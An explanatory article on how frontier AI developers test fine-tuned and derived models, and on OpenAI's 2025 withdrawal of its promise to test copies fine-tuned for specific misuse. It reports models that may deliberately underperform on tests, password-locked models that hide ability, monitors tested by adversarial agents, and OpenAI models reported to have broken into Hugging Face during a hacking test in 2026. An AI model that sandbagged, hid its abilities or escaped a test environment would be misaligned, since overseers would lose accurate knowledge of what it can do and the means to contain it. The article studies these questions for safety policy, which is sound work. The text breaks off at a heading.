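# Safety testing of fine-tuned and derived versions of frontier AI models, and the requirement OpenAI dropped in 2025

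## How models are modified, and what a safety framework tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. But models are usually modified after they are first finished. Developers train them further, shrink them and sell specialised versions. Customers adapt them to their own work, and if a developer publishes the model itself, anyone can alter it without asking the developer. Each change raises the questions of whether the original test results still apply and who, if anyone, should repeat the tests.

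### Fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, which uses most of the computing power, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting an enormous body of text. In post-training, they turn the model into a usable assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

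Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It starts from the model's existing weights and adjusts them slightly with each example. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Because the earlier training is already done, both methods cost far less than training a comparable model from scratch.

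Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. The developer has the larger model answer many questions and trains the smaller one on the answers. The smaller model is cheaper to run and keeps much of the larger one's skill, at least on the kinds of question the developer chose.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting from 16 bits to 4 rounds every weight and cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter. The conversion doesn't train the model on anything new, but the rounding can change its answers.

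### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out which abilities the company will test for, what level of ability is too high, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

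The tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than what its safeguards allow users to get. Safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access, stop a capability from causing harm. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR co-founder Beth Barnes says her team starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, asks what a model would have to do in that story, and turns those activities into repeatable tasks. She says an ordinary benchmark is usually just a data set, often with no particular harm in mind.

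Developers test some models more thoroughly than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large developers, testing often starts with a simple comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that its developer judged safe, the developer may stop there. Otherwise, testers look for a specific skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. In the most resource-intensive test, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the whole attack process, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success. The simple comparison matters a good deal for modified models, because a developer can easily argue that a smaller or lightly altered version is no more capable than the original.

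The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to test results. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI requires safeguards. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give meaningful help to a person with only basic training who wants to make a known biological threat.

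Before deployment, OpenAI's staff run automated tests with warning scores set in advance and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model is below the thresholds, ask for deeper testing by experts, or find that the model has crossed a threshold. If it has crossed one, a second report covers the safeguards, and the group advises whether they are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

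### Ability and willingness

A model may score low on a capability evaluation because it cannot do the task, or because it can but refuses. "Willingness" here means how readily a model complies with a request, and does not imply an inner will. Fine-tuning can change ability, willingness or both, so a test result for one version of a model may not hold for another.

The clearest example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download, run and retrain it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained copies of it to be as dangerous as they could. On one set of long-form biology questions, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the human experts' baseline. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the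 copy still fell short of the experts, even after the team added training data aimed at that weakness. The researchers attributed the gains over the whole training run partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to real improvement in biology.

To keep refusals from hiding what a model can do, developers test a refusal-free version, which almost never declines a request. Wallace and colleagues made theirs with a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment of the training settings the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A refusal-free version is often a fine-tuned model, but this training makes the model more willing to comply. METR distinguishes it from fine-tuning that improves a model's performance on the dangerous task. A company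 may remove refusals before every test and never train the model on the dangerous task.

Both are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as the score a model would probably reach after as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in, whether through fine-tuning, better prompts or more computing time per answer. Some further improvement is always possible, so there is no natural stopping point, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough. Wallace and colleagues set a limit by assuming an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

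Prompting alone can fail to reveal an ability that a model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) demonstrated this with models trained to imitate weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. It then measured how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning could recover without the password. The set-up is artificial, but it lets testers know for certain what the model can do, which is almost never possible in natural cases.

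Fine-tuning can uncover an ability a model already has or add a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model do reliably what was already within its reach, and "creation" for training that extends that reach. Training that raises a model's success rate on a puzzle from one in five hundred attempts to nine in ten would be elicitation. Safety testers use the word more loosely, which seems right for their purpose, since an attacker who fine-tunes a model gains the ability either way. The distinction still affects how much a short burst of test training can prove, because an ability far outside the model's present reach may need more data and computing than the testers used.

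### One model and its relatives

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer finishes training it in January and starts selling access in March. Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's machines.

In February a safety team copies the weights and trains the copy to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, such as attacking computer networks. The developer tests this copy, called a fine-tuned test version, perhaps with outside evaluators, and does not release it. The tests give an estimate of what Heron could become if someone else trained it the same way. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss for this purpose, and OpenAI did not release them. Overall, the copies performed below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already placed under the High threshold. Such an estimate becomes outdated as outsiders find better techniques,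 and OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later.

In June the developer releases two new products: Heron Mini, which is distilled and quantized, and Heron Code, which has had extra training in programming. Both are derived models, meaning released models made from an earlier one by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. The developer holds the weights and chooses the release date, so it can run any test it likes beforehand. It has to decide whether it can rely on Heron's test results instead of running new tests. It may well be able to for Heron Mini, if that model is weaker than Heron in every area. Relying on them is riskier for Heron Code, because a model that has become better at repairing software may also have become better at finding ways to break it. Wallace and colleagues point out that harmless training in science or cybersecurity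 can produce dangerous skills as a by-product.

In September a drug company uploads several thousand of its laboratory records to the developer's fine-tuning service and gets a customer-tuned model, a version of Heron for its own staff. The customer chooses the data, while the developer's machines do the training and store the result. Either company could test the model, but only once it exists, and by then the service may have produced thousands of others. The developer can test the service in advance by fine-tuning Heron on the sort of data a malicious customer might upload. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can prompt a new evaluation of an existing model. That wording covers opening the service but does not mention the models customers then make with it.

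The following year the developer publishes Heron's weights. A stranger downloads them, trains away the model's refusals and posts the result online. Someone else trains a copy on hacking exercises and keeps it private. The developer cannot test models it has never heard of, and it cannot recall the weights. Independent researchers can examine the posted copy, but only the maker of the private copy can examine that one. The developer's last chance to learn about either is therefore before publication, and it can do so only by building a similar version itself. OpenAI reasoned this way in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), writing that a rigorous assessment of an open-weights release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. People have already published "uncensored" copies of many earlier open models. METR extends the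 argument to models whose weights are supposed to stay private, because a thief could fine-tune them too.

### Fine-tuning as a method and as an object of testing

The developer makes Heron's test version by fine-tuning the model in order to test it. Heron Code and the drug company's model were fine-tuned for other reasons, and the question is whether anyone should test the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers both situations. It lists fine-tuning among the tools for measuring a model's greatest capability before safeguards are in place, and it recommends testing the safeguards again whenever a developer fine-tunes the model further.

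A framework can require developers to test copies trained on dangerous tasks without requiring them to test every model they release, or the reverse. Suppose Heron's developer had to train a copy of each new frontier model on each dangerous task and test the copy before launch. Heron would get its test version in February, but Heron Code and the drug company's model would reach their users untested. Suppose instead that the developer had to test every model before anyone used it, with prompts alone and with refusals removed. It would test Heron Code and the drug company's model, but would not find out what Heron could do after training on a dangerous task. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was closer to the first rule. In it, the company promised to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", but did not promise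 to test the models that its customers fine-tuned.

The two rules overlap in what they can establish. If a copy of Heron stays well below a threshold after intensive training on a dangerous task, a customer's lighter training on ordinary data probably won't push it over, so a demanding test of the original can replace many tests of its modified versions. This holds only for the abilities the test version was trained in, and only if that training was at least as strong as the customer's. The test also provides little evidence about the model's willingness to help with dangerous tasks, which a customer's data might change unintentionally.

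The distinction matters for a dispute over OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new framework because it "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models". That phrase could describe Heron's test version and the drug company's model equally well.

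## The requirement OpenAI dropped in April 2025

### The promise of December 2023

In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people. Each model would get two ratings per category, a pre-mitigation rating without safeguards and a post-mitigation rating with them.

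OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned versions was part of the pre-mitigation rating. OpenAI wanted that rating to reflect the "worst known case", meaning a model specifically tailored to the kind of harm under test. It promised to run its evaluations on base models, with carefully written prompts where those would help, and also on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no mitigations in place. A misuse vector is a way someone could use the model to do harm, such as getting help to grow a pathogen. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning, like tailored prompting, may bring out more of a model's ability in one area than ordinary use would.

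Testing a version with refusals removed would have been easier, but it would not have met the requirement as worded, because removing refusals doesn't tailor a model to any particular misuse. To do what it had promised, OpenAI would have had to train copies on the dangerous tasks, as Wallace and colleagues later did with gpt-oss.

OpenAI also promised to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. In particular, it promised to test whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute usually means the computing power used for training, adjusted upwards for more efficient algorithms. Taken literally, the promise would have required many extra training runs. For example, a model trained with eight times the effective compute of its predecessor is three doublings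 ahead of it. Making one fine-tuned test version for each of the four categories at each doubling would take twelve extra training runs, each followed by its own evaluations. But OpenAI never specified how much training a test version should get or where to start counting the doublings, which left it considerable room to do less.

If a model's pre-mitigation rating reached high in any category, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft and delay the release until safeguards brought the post-mitigation rating down to medium. If the rating reached critical, OpenAI had to bring the post-mitigation rating down to high before developing the model further. Test results from a fine-tuned version could therefore delay a product that OpenAI never intended to let outsiders fine-tune.

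The promise covered only copies that OpenAI would train for its own use, not models tuned by customers, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing the results of its tests on fine-tuned versions. Reports and decisions would go to the board and be visible inside the company, with redactions. Independent auditors would check the evaluations at intervals chosen by the internal Safety Advisory Group, or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked. Anyone else had to rely on what OpenAI chose to report to learn whether it was training these copies, mainly in its system cards, the published reports on the testing of released models.

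### How far OpenAI kept it

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used those public reports to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and published his review in early 2025 as *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable" and wrote that no other company had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task. But he found only limited evidence of follow-through, and concluded that it was not clear OpenAI was doing what it had said.

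A review of this kind can't distinguish tests that OpenAI skipped from tests it ran but didn't report. But OpenAI had plenty of opportunities to describe such a test. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, lists six releases for which the company had already published findings under the framework: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

Adler's findings disappointed one commenter, whose team had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022. He wrote that he had argued at the time that the effort would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He said his colleagues agreed and expected to reach that point after starting with weaker methods. Almost three years later, he was a little surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. Another commenter objected that nobody can test the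 most capable version of a model at release, because outsiders keep improving the software around it long afterwards. Adler largely accepted this, but replied that companies sometimes already have domain-specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those.

The promise was also hard to follow inside OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee said that details of safety procedures were compartmentalized and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The 2023 framework had made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for designing and running the evaluations and for reporting every month to the Safety Advisory Group. By April 2025, two heads of that team had left the role. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role some weeks before version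 2 came out. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. This makes it harder to say who was responsible for running a test, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI missed one.

The week before version 2 of the framework appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Training and evaluating a separate copy of a model for each kind of misuse is slow, and a schedule of days would leave little time for it. When Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new framework, said that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous", and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. The spokesperson was responding about the pace of testing in general and did not address fine-tuned test versions.

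No US law at the time required OpenAI to show whether it had kept its word. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that companies had no legal duty to tell the public what their models could do. For the period from December 2023 to April 2025, one can conclude only that Adler, who was well placed to know what to look for, could not confirm from OpenAI's published reports that it had kept its word.

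### The wording of version 2

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was working on a revised framework, to appear later that year, that would refine its risk thresholds, its mitigation strategies "and more". It published version 2 on 15 April.

In a short passage on elicitation in Version 2, OpenAI says it aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model it is about to deploy. It lists three measures: the highest-capability settings, a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the evaluations, and the best scaffolds available at the time. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI adds that these measures should be tailored to the access it expects people to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

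The two versions differ in several ways at once:

| | 2023 framework | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to approximate | "Worst known case" | High end of what threat actors can be expected to elicit |
| Versions to test | Base models, and copies fine-tuned for each misuse vector | The deployment candidate, with refusals reduced to a negligible rate |
| Training on a dangerous task | Promised, whoever would have access | Given as an example, for models whose weights will be released |
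| Timing | Before, during and after training, including when effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and at a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
| Who sees the results | The board and staff, with redactions | The public, for major deployments, with redactions |

Most of the practical difference comes from the change of standard, from how dangerous a model could become by any method OpenAI knew of to how much the people OpenAI expects to have access could get out of it. The two standards give nearly the same answer when OpenAI publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it. When OpenAI keeps the weights private, outsiders usually can't train the model on pathogen data, so version 2 gives OpenAI a reason to leave that training out of its tests. Whether this is a good reason depends on how much a fine-tuned copy reveals that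 OpenAI would miss by prompting the model and testing a version that doesn't refuse.

Version 2 is stricter than the 2023 version in some respects. OpenAI now promises to publish the scope of its testing and its evaluation results for major deployments, which would have made Adler's review easier. It also promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve. It now explicitly includes testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests, whereas in 2023 it wrote only that tests would run without mitigations.

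### Does the example make a rule?

Adler read the new wording to mean that OpenAI would now test fine-tuned versions only of models whose weights it will release. But the wording doesn't strictly limit the testing to those models or strictly require it for them.

"E.g." marks the release of weights as an example, so the principle behind it could also cover other cases. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune some of its models through a paid service, and a thief could fine-tune stolen weights. OpenAI plans for theft by requiring stronger security for any model at the High threshold. If its threat model for a hosted model included either these customers or thieves, tailoring the tests to their access would mean fine-tuning the model.

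However, the sentence doesn't bind OpenAI even in the case it names. The 2023 wording was "we will be running them", whereas in version 2 measures "should be tailored", with fine-tuning given in brackets as an example. A company could release a model's weights without fine-tuning it first and still argue that it had tailored its tests in some other way. That argument would be weak, but the text doesn't quite rule it out.

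A few other passages allow fine-tuned testing without requiring it. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", an expert investigation that may include any activity the group requests. For models that might deliberately underperform on tests, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on their ability. An appendix on safeguards describes testers training "an arbitrarily adversarial agent" to see whether OpenAI's monitoring catches it. This resembles the 2023 promise, though the trained copy is used to test the monitor. OpenAI labels the appendix illustrative and warns against reading it as a checklist.

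Adler was right that OpenAI had dropped a requirement, but slightly too definite about what replaced it. The 2023 version promised fine-tuned test versions, so an employee or journalist could have asked OpenAI where the one for a particular model was. Under version 2, they can still expect an answer for a model with open weights. For a model that OpenAI hosts itself, the company can reply that its threat model did not call for a fine-tuned test version.

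OpenAI's later conduct fits the example. It fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss before releasing the weights. The experiments covered two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under version 2 (biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity) but omitted the third, AI self-improvement. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether releasing the weights was wise. This is a single case, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to take care because it could not withdraw the model after release.

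### Adler's criticism and how it travelled

When version 2 came out, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and that its list of changes had left this reduction out. But he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and noted that the update had probably taken considerable work and wasn't strictly required. Euronews Next, in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), quoted him as saying that people could totally disagree about whether testing fine-tuned models was necessary, and that it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than "to keep it and just not follow". Either way, he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

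Adler's objection that day was therefore mainly that OpenAI had not clearly announced the change. Even someone who thought the tests a waste of time could agree that a company should announce when it withdraws a safety promise. Adler does think the tests matter, and had argued in an essay a few months earlier that every leading developer should run them. A clear announcement from OpenAI would not have addressed that argument.

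The press reports blurred his complaint. Fortune's article, Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), was the source of the ambiguous phrase about "safety tests of fine-tuned models". Euronews Next described the 2023 commitment correctly but then reported that OpenAI would now test only models whose weights it was going to release. Read literally, this is wrong, because under version 2 every covered model goes through automated capability evaluations before deployment, and most of those models are never released as weights. The commitment OpenAI had narrowed was to *train* copies of models for the tests. Obsolete came closest, describing an abandoned promise to test models "finetuned to perform better in certain risky domains, like bioengineering".

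Fine-tuning was a minor part of the public argument. Goldman and Kahn's headline was about OpenAI's decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Apart from Adler, they quoted six named critics or commentators, none of whom mentioned fine-tuned test versions. Three discussed persuasion, and two others, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the longtime OpenAI critic Gary Marcus, objected to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

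Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the openness of companies that publish their thinking, but worried about goalposts moving just as AI systems "seem to be inching up on particular risks". Her concern is closely related to Adler's point. OpenAI said in version 2 that its models were about to become capable enough to create meaningful risks of severe harm. A fine-tuned test version is most informative at that stage, when the ordinary model scores a little below a threshold and it is unclear whether some extra training would push it over.

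None of the three articles includes a reply from OpenAI to Adler. Euronews Next instead asked OpenAI about the missing safety report for GPT-4.1, and had received no answer when it published. OpenAI's spokesperson talked to Obsolete about staffing and the pace of testing.

### The list of changes

Version 2 ends with a twelve-item change log, introduced by "Key changes include". In the sixth item, on elicitation, OpenAI says that version 2 explains its approach more fully and that it "will consider a range of techniques" to bring the test version close to the most capability it expects threat actors to draw out. OpenAI also defines the automated evaluations and the expert deep dives there, but doesn't mention fine-tuning or its earlier promise.

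This gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI noted in the log that its approach to elicitation had changed, and a careful reader who then checked the passage would find the new wording. The heading also covers only the key changes. But OpenAI described the revision as an addition of detail, when it also replaced a commitment with a weaker one, "We will consider a range of techniques". A reader who did not already know the 2023 text could not learn this from the item.

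OpenAI is more open about other changes in the same log. It writes that it is removing the levels "low" and "medium" because they played no operational role, and that it will handle persuasion outside the framework. It "deprioritizes" the safety drills it had promised to hold at least once a year, citing a shift towards continuous testing of its safeguards. It also drops its 2023 promise to repeat capability evaluations on the model with safeguards in place, calling that approach "flawed". Since OpenAI disclosed these changes, it could also have disclosed that it no longer commits to fine-tuning test versions of models whose weights it keeps, so Adler's charge of omission is justified.

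"Quietly" may suggest more intention than the evidence supports, because the log omits other reductions as well. Version 2 drops the promise to repeat evaluations when effective compute more than doubled, and the log does not record the change. The 2023 framework also provided for independent audits of the evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The log omits this change too. The omissions could equally have arisen because a team rewrote the document from scratch and summarised its new features, or because OpenAI wished to hide one particular retreat. The accompanying announcement describes "targeted improvements" and does not mention fine-tuned test versions.

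In another part of version 2, OpenAI does promise to say so publicly if it ever lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model. Adler was asking it to do much the same when it lowers its standard of testing.

### How other analysts read version 2

Analysts who studied the new framework in detail disagreed about its quality, and their main objections concerned other parts of it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, judged it clearly better than the old one in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found its structure more sensible and its thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together clearer. He also called it underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, the danger that a model itself pursues harmful ends. OpenAI listed kinds of safeguard without saying how sure it must be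 that they work, so in his view the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The passage on elicitation has the same weakness, because OpenAI names techniques and an aim but decides for itself how much effort is enough.

Stein-Perlman also made a point that favours OpenAI's approach. In a forum copy of the post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that misuse of biology and cybersecurity abilities seemed relatively low-stakes for models that the developer hosts, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light first and the developer could then withdraw the model. He was discussing thresholds, but the same reasoning supports testing open-weights models more strictly than hosted ones. It depends on the misuse becoming visible in time, and it is weaker if the model is stolen, because OpenAI could not withdraw the thief's copy.

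Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* focused on persuasion. OpenAI had argued that persuasion risk fell outside its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz agreed that society must respond in many ways but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". He quoted the old critical threshold, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the company's reasoning and got the answer that it was logically coherent but strategically unconvincing.

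The removal of persuasion and the change to fine-tuned testing are connected, although critics discussed them separately. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised fine-tuned test versions for all four categories, so it should have been training one copy to be as persuasive as possible, and another for nuclear and radiological threats if it treated those as separate misuse vectors. Version 2 applies its elicitation standard to only three tracked areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of what it used to call model autonomy, to a list of topics for further research. So even for an open-weight model, the example in version 2 gives no reason to expect OpenAI to train a copy in manipulation.

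### Version 2 under strain in 2026

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 text more than a year later. By May 2026 it had added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said it would keep using and developing for the most serious risks, including where its own practices go further than the law demands. The new document brings back one subject that version 2 had dropped, harmful manipulation, but does not restore the promise of fine-tuned test versions. As in version 2, OpenAI commits to automated evaluations before deployment, backed by expert testing, and treats the result of any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. It adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because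 it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This caution could partly substitute for a fine-tuned test, but only when OpenAI's other evidence has already raised the doubt.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One expert it interviewed thought that, on a plain reading, they had, since the attack ran over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown software flaws. Fortune also noted that the threshold's wording left room for dispute, because it requires a model to be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

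On 18 August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and had found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin writes that most of the framework dates from December 2023. That is true of the general scheme of tracked risks, thresholds and an advisory group, but OpenAI had removed some parts in 2025, including its promise to test fine-tuned versions.

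The measures OpenAI announced in August were mostly about monitoring models while they train and run. A new system checks a model's internal activity as it produces text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, and OpenAI made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. The company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that no such monitoring had been running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The 2023 promise was meant to prevent such underestimates. It's impossible to say whether testing a fine-tuned version would have prevented this one, since the failure may have come from how OpenAI judged the model during training rather than from a missing test.

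Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It made this judgement under the existing Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but judging by the link, it had not. The lack of a fine-tuned test version now matters little for Astra's cybersecurity rating, since no test could raise it further. The gap remains for Astra's other two ratings, and for smaller models that score below High in every category.

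OpenAI set out its safety practices again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, organised by stage. It described sandboxes to contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public can. This was a statement of practice, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Until it does, the bracketed example from April 2025 remains its published rule of thumb on when to fine-tune a model to test it.

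## Whether testing without fine-tuning is enough

OpenAI has never explained in one place why it should train a model on a dangerous task only when users' access warrants it. It gives parts of the reasoning in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in the passage on elicitation and in its explanation of why it revised the document, but readers have to infer the rest.

### OpenAI's reasoning

The argument needs four premises:

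- A test should come close to what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model that OpenAI is about to release. OpenAI states this directly.
- People who use a hosted model cannot retrain it freely. This is an inference from the way OpenAI ties its test methods to the access it expects people to have.
- A version that almost never refuses, running at the highest settings with the best available scaffolds, comes close to the most that users without the weights could get. OpenAI names these measures and their purpose. It doesn't say that they are enough without further training, though its rule makes little sense otherwise.
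- Frequent releases need tests that scale. OpenAI states this too. It can now improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and wants automated tests that keep up, with deeper investigations from time to time to check them. The link to fine-tuned test versions is an inference, but a separate training run for each kind of misuse clearly scales badly.

If all four are true, a company that trains a dangerous copy of every hosted model spends time and money measuring a danger that no user could create. Most critics would accept matching tests to a realistic attacker, but they dispute which attackers are realistic and how much a trained copy can do that a merely compliant one cannot.

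### Two possible scores for Heron

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, is tested on laboratory troubleshooting. Its developer has decided in advance that a score of 60 suggests a model may have reached the High threshold. A refusal-free version of Heron, with a web browser and the highest settings, scores 50, and the developer stops testing there. A copy trained on the task might have scored 56, below the cutoff, or 67, above it.

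If Heron would have scored 56 after the training, skipping the training made no difference to the rating, because the developer would have rated Heron below High either way. If it would have scored 67, the developer has released a model that someone with the weights and enough skill could push over the threshold, without the safeguards that a High rating would have required. The refusal-free version scores 50 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from this test alone which case it is in.

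The developer can still make an informed guess if it knows how much training has added to similar models. A gap of 10 points is reassuring if earlier copies gained at most 5, but not if some gained 15. The developer can only learn this by training copies of at least some models. OpenAI could use some of its periodic deeper investigations to train a copy and check how far the automated tests fall short, but it doesn't promise to.

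A score just below a threshold matters because companies have long used low scores as evidence of safety. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that developers implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. A low score is weak evidence if the testers made little effort to raise it. In the same article, in early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was about right for OpenAI's strongest models, at least in biology, since by July 2025 the company was treating its ChatGPT agent model as High. Once a model has that rating, its developer has to rely on safeguards, and testing a fine-tuned version could change the rating only by showing that the model had reached Critical. Such testing is most useful for models that still count as incapable,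 including many smaller and open-weight ones.

### Who can get at the weights

OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service already lets some users retrain its hosted models, within limits. OpenAI can reply that it controls the service. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lists fine-tuning access, along with rate limits, among the conditions it can vary by user as a safeguard. Opening the service can also prompt a new evaluation, which answers the objection if that evaluation includes fine-tuning, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it must.

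Theft is a harder case, because a thief can retrain the model without limits. To prevent it, OpenAI requires layered defences, tightly restricted staff access and regular outside audits for any model at the High threshold. These measures must account for both external and internal adversaries. If they work, OpenAI can reasonably leave theft out of its threat model when it decides how to test.

But OpenAI requires this standard of security only for models it has already rated High. Heron scored 50 without fine-tuning, so a developer following the same policy would not have to meet that standard. If a fine-tuned copy would have scored 67, a thief could steal the less protected model and train it past the threshold. The developer would have left theft out of the test because it trusted its security, then used the test result to decide how much security the model needed.

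OpenAI has two reasonable replies to this. First, it does protect models below High. Its later Frontier Governance Framework describes encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, and doesn't limit these measures to High models. Second, a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than those anyone can download. But the second reply fails for a model that is well ahead of every open-weight model and still just below High. Testing a fine-tuned version of such a model would be worthwhile even if OpenAI never intended to release its weights.

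### Abilities that a refusal-free version may not show

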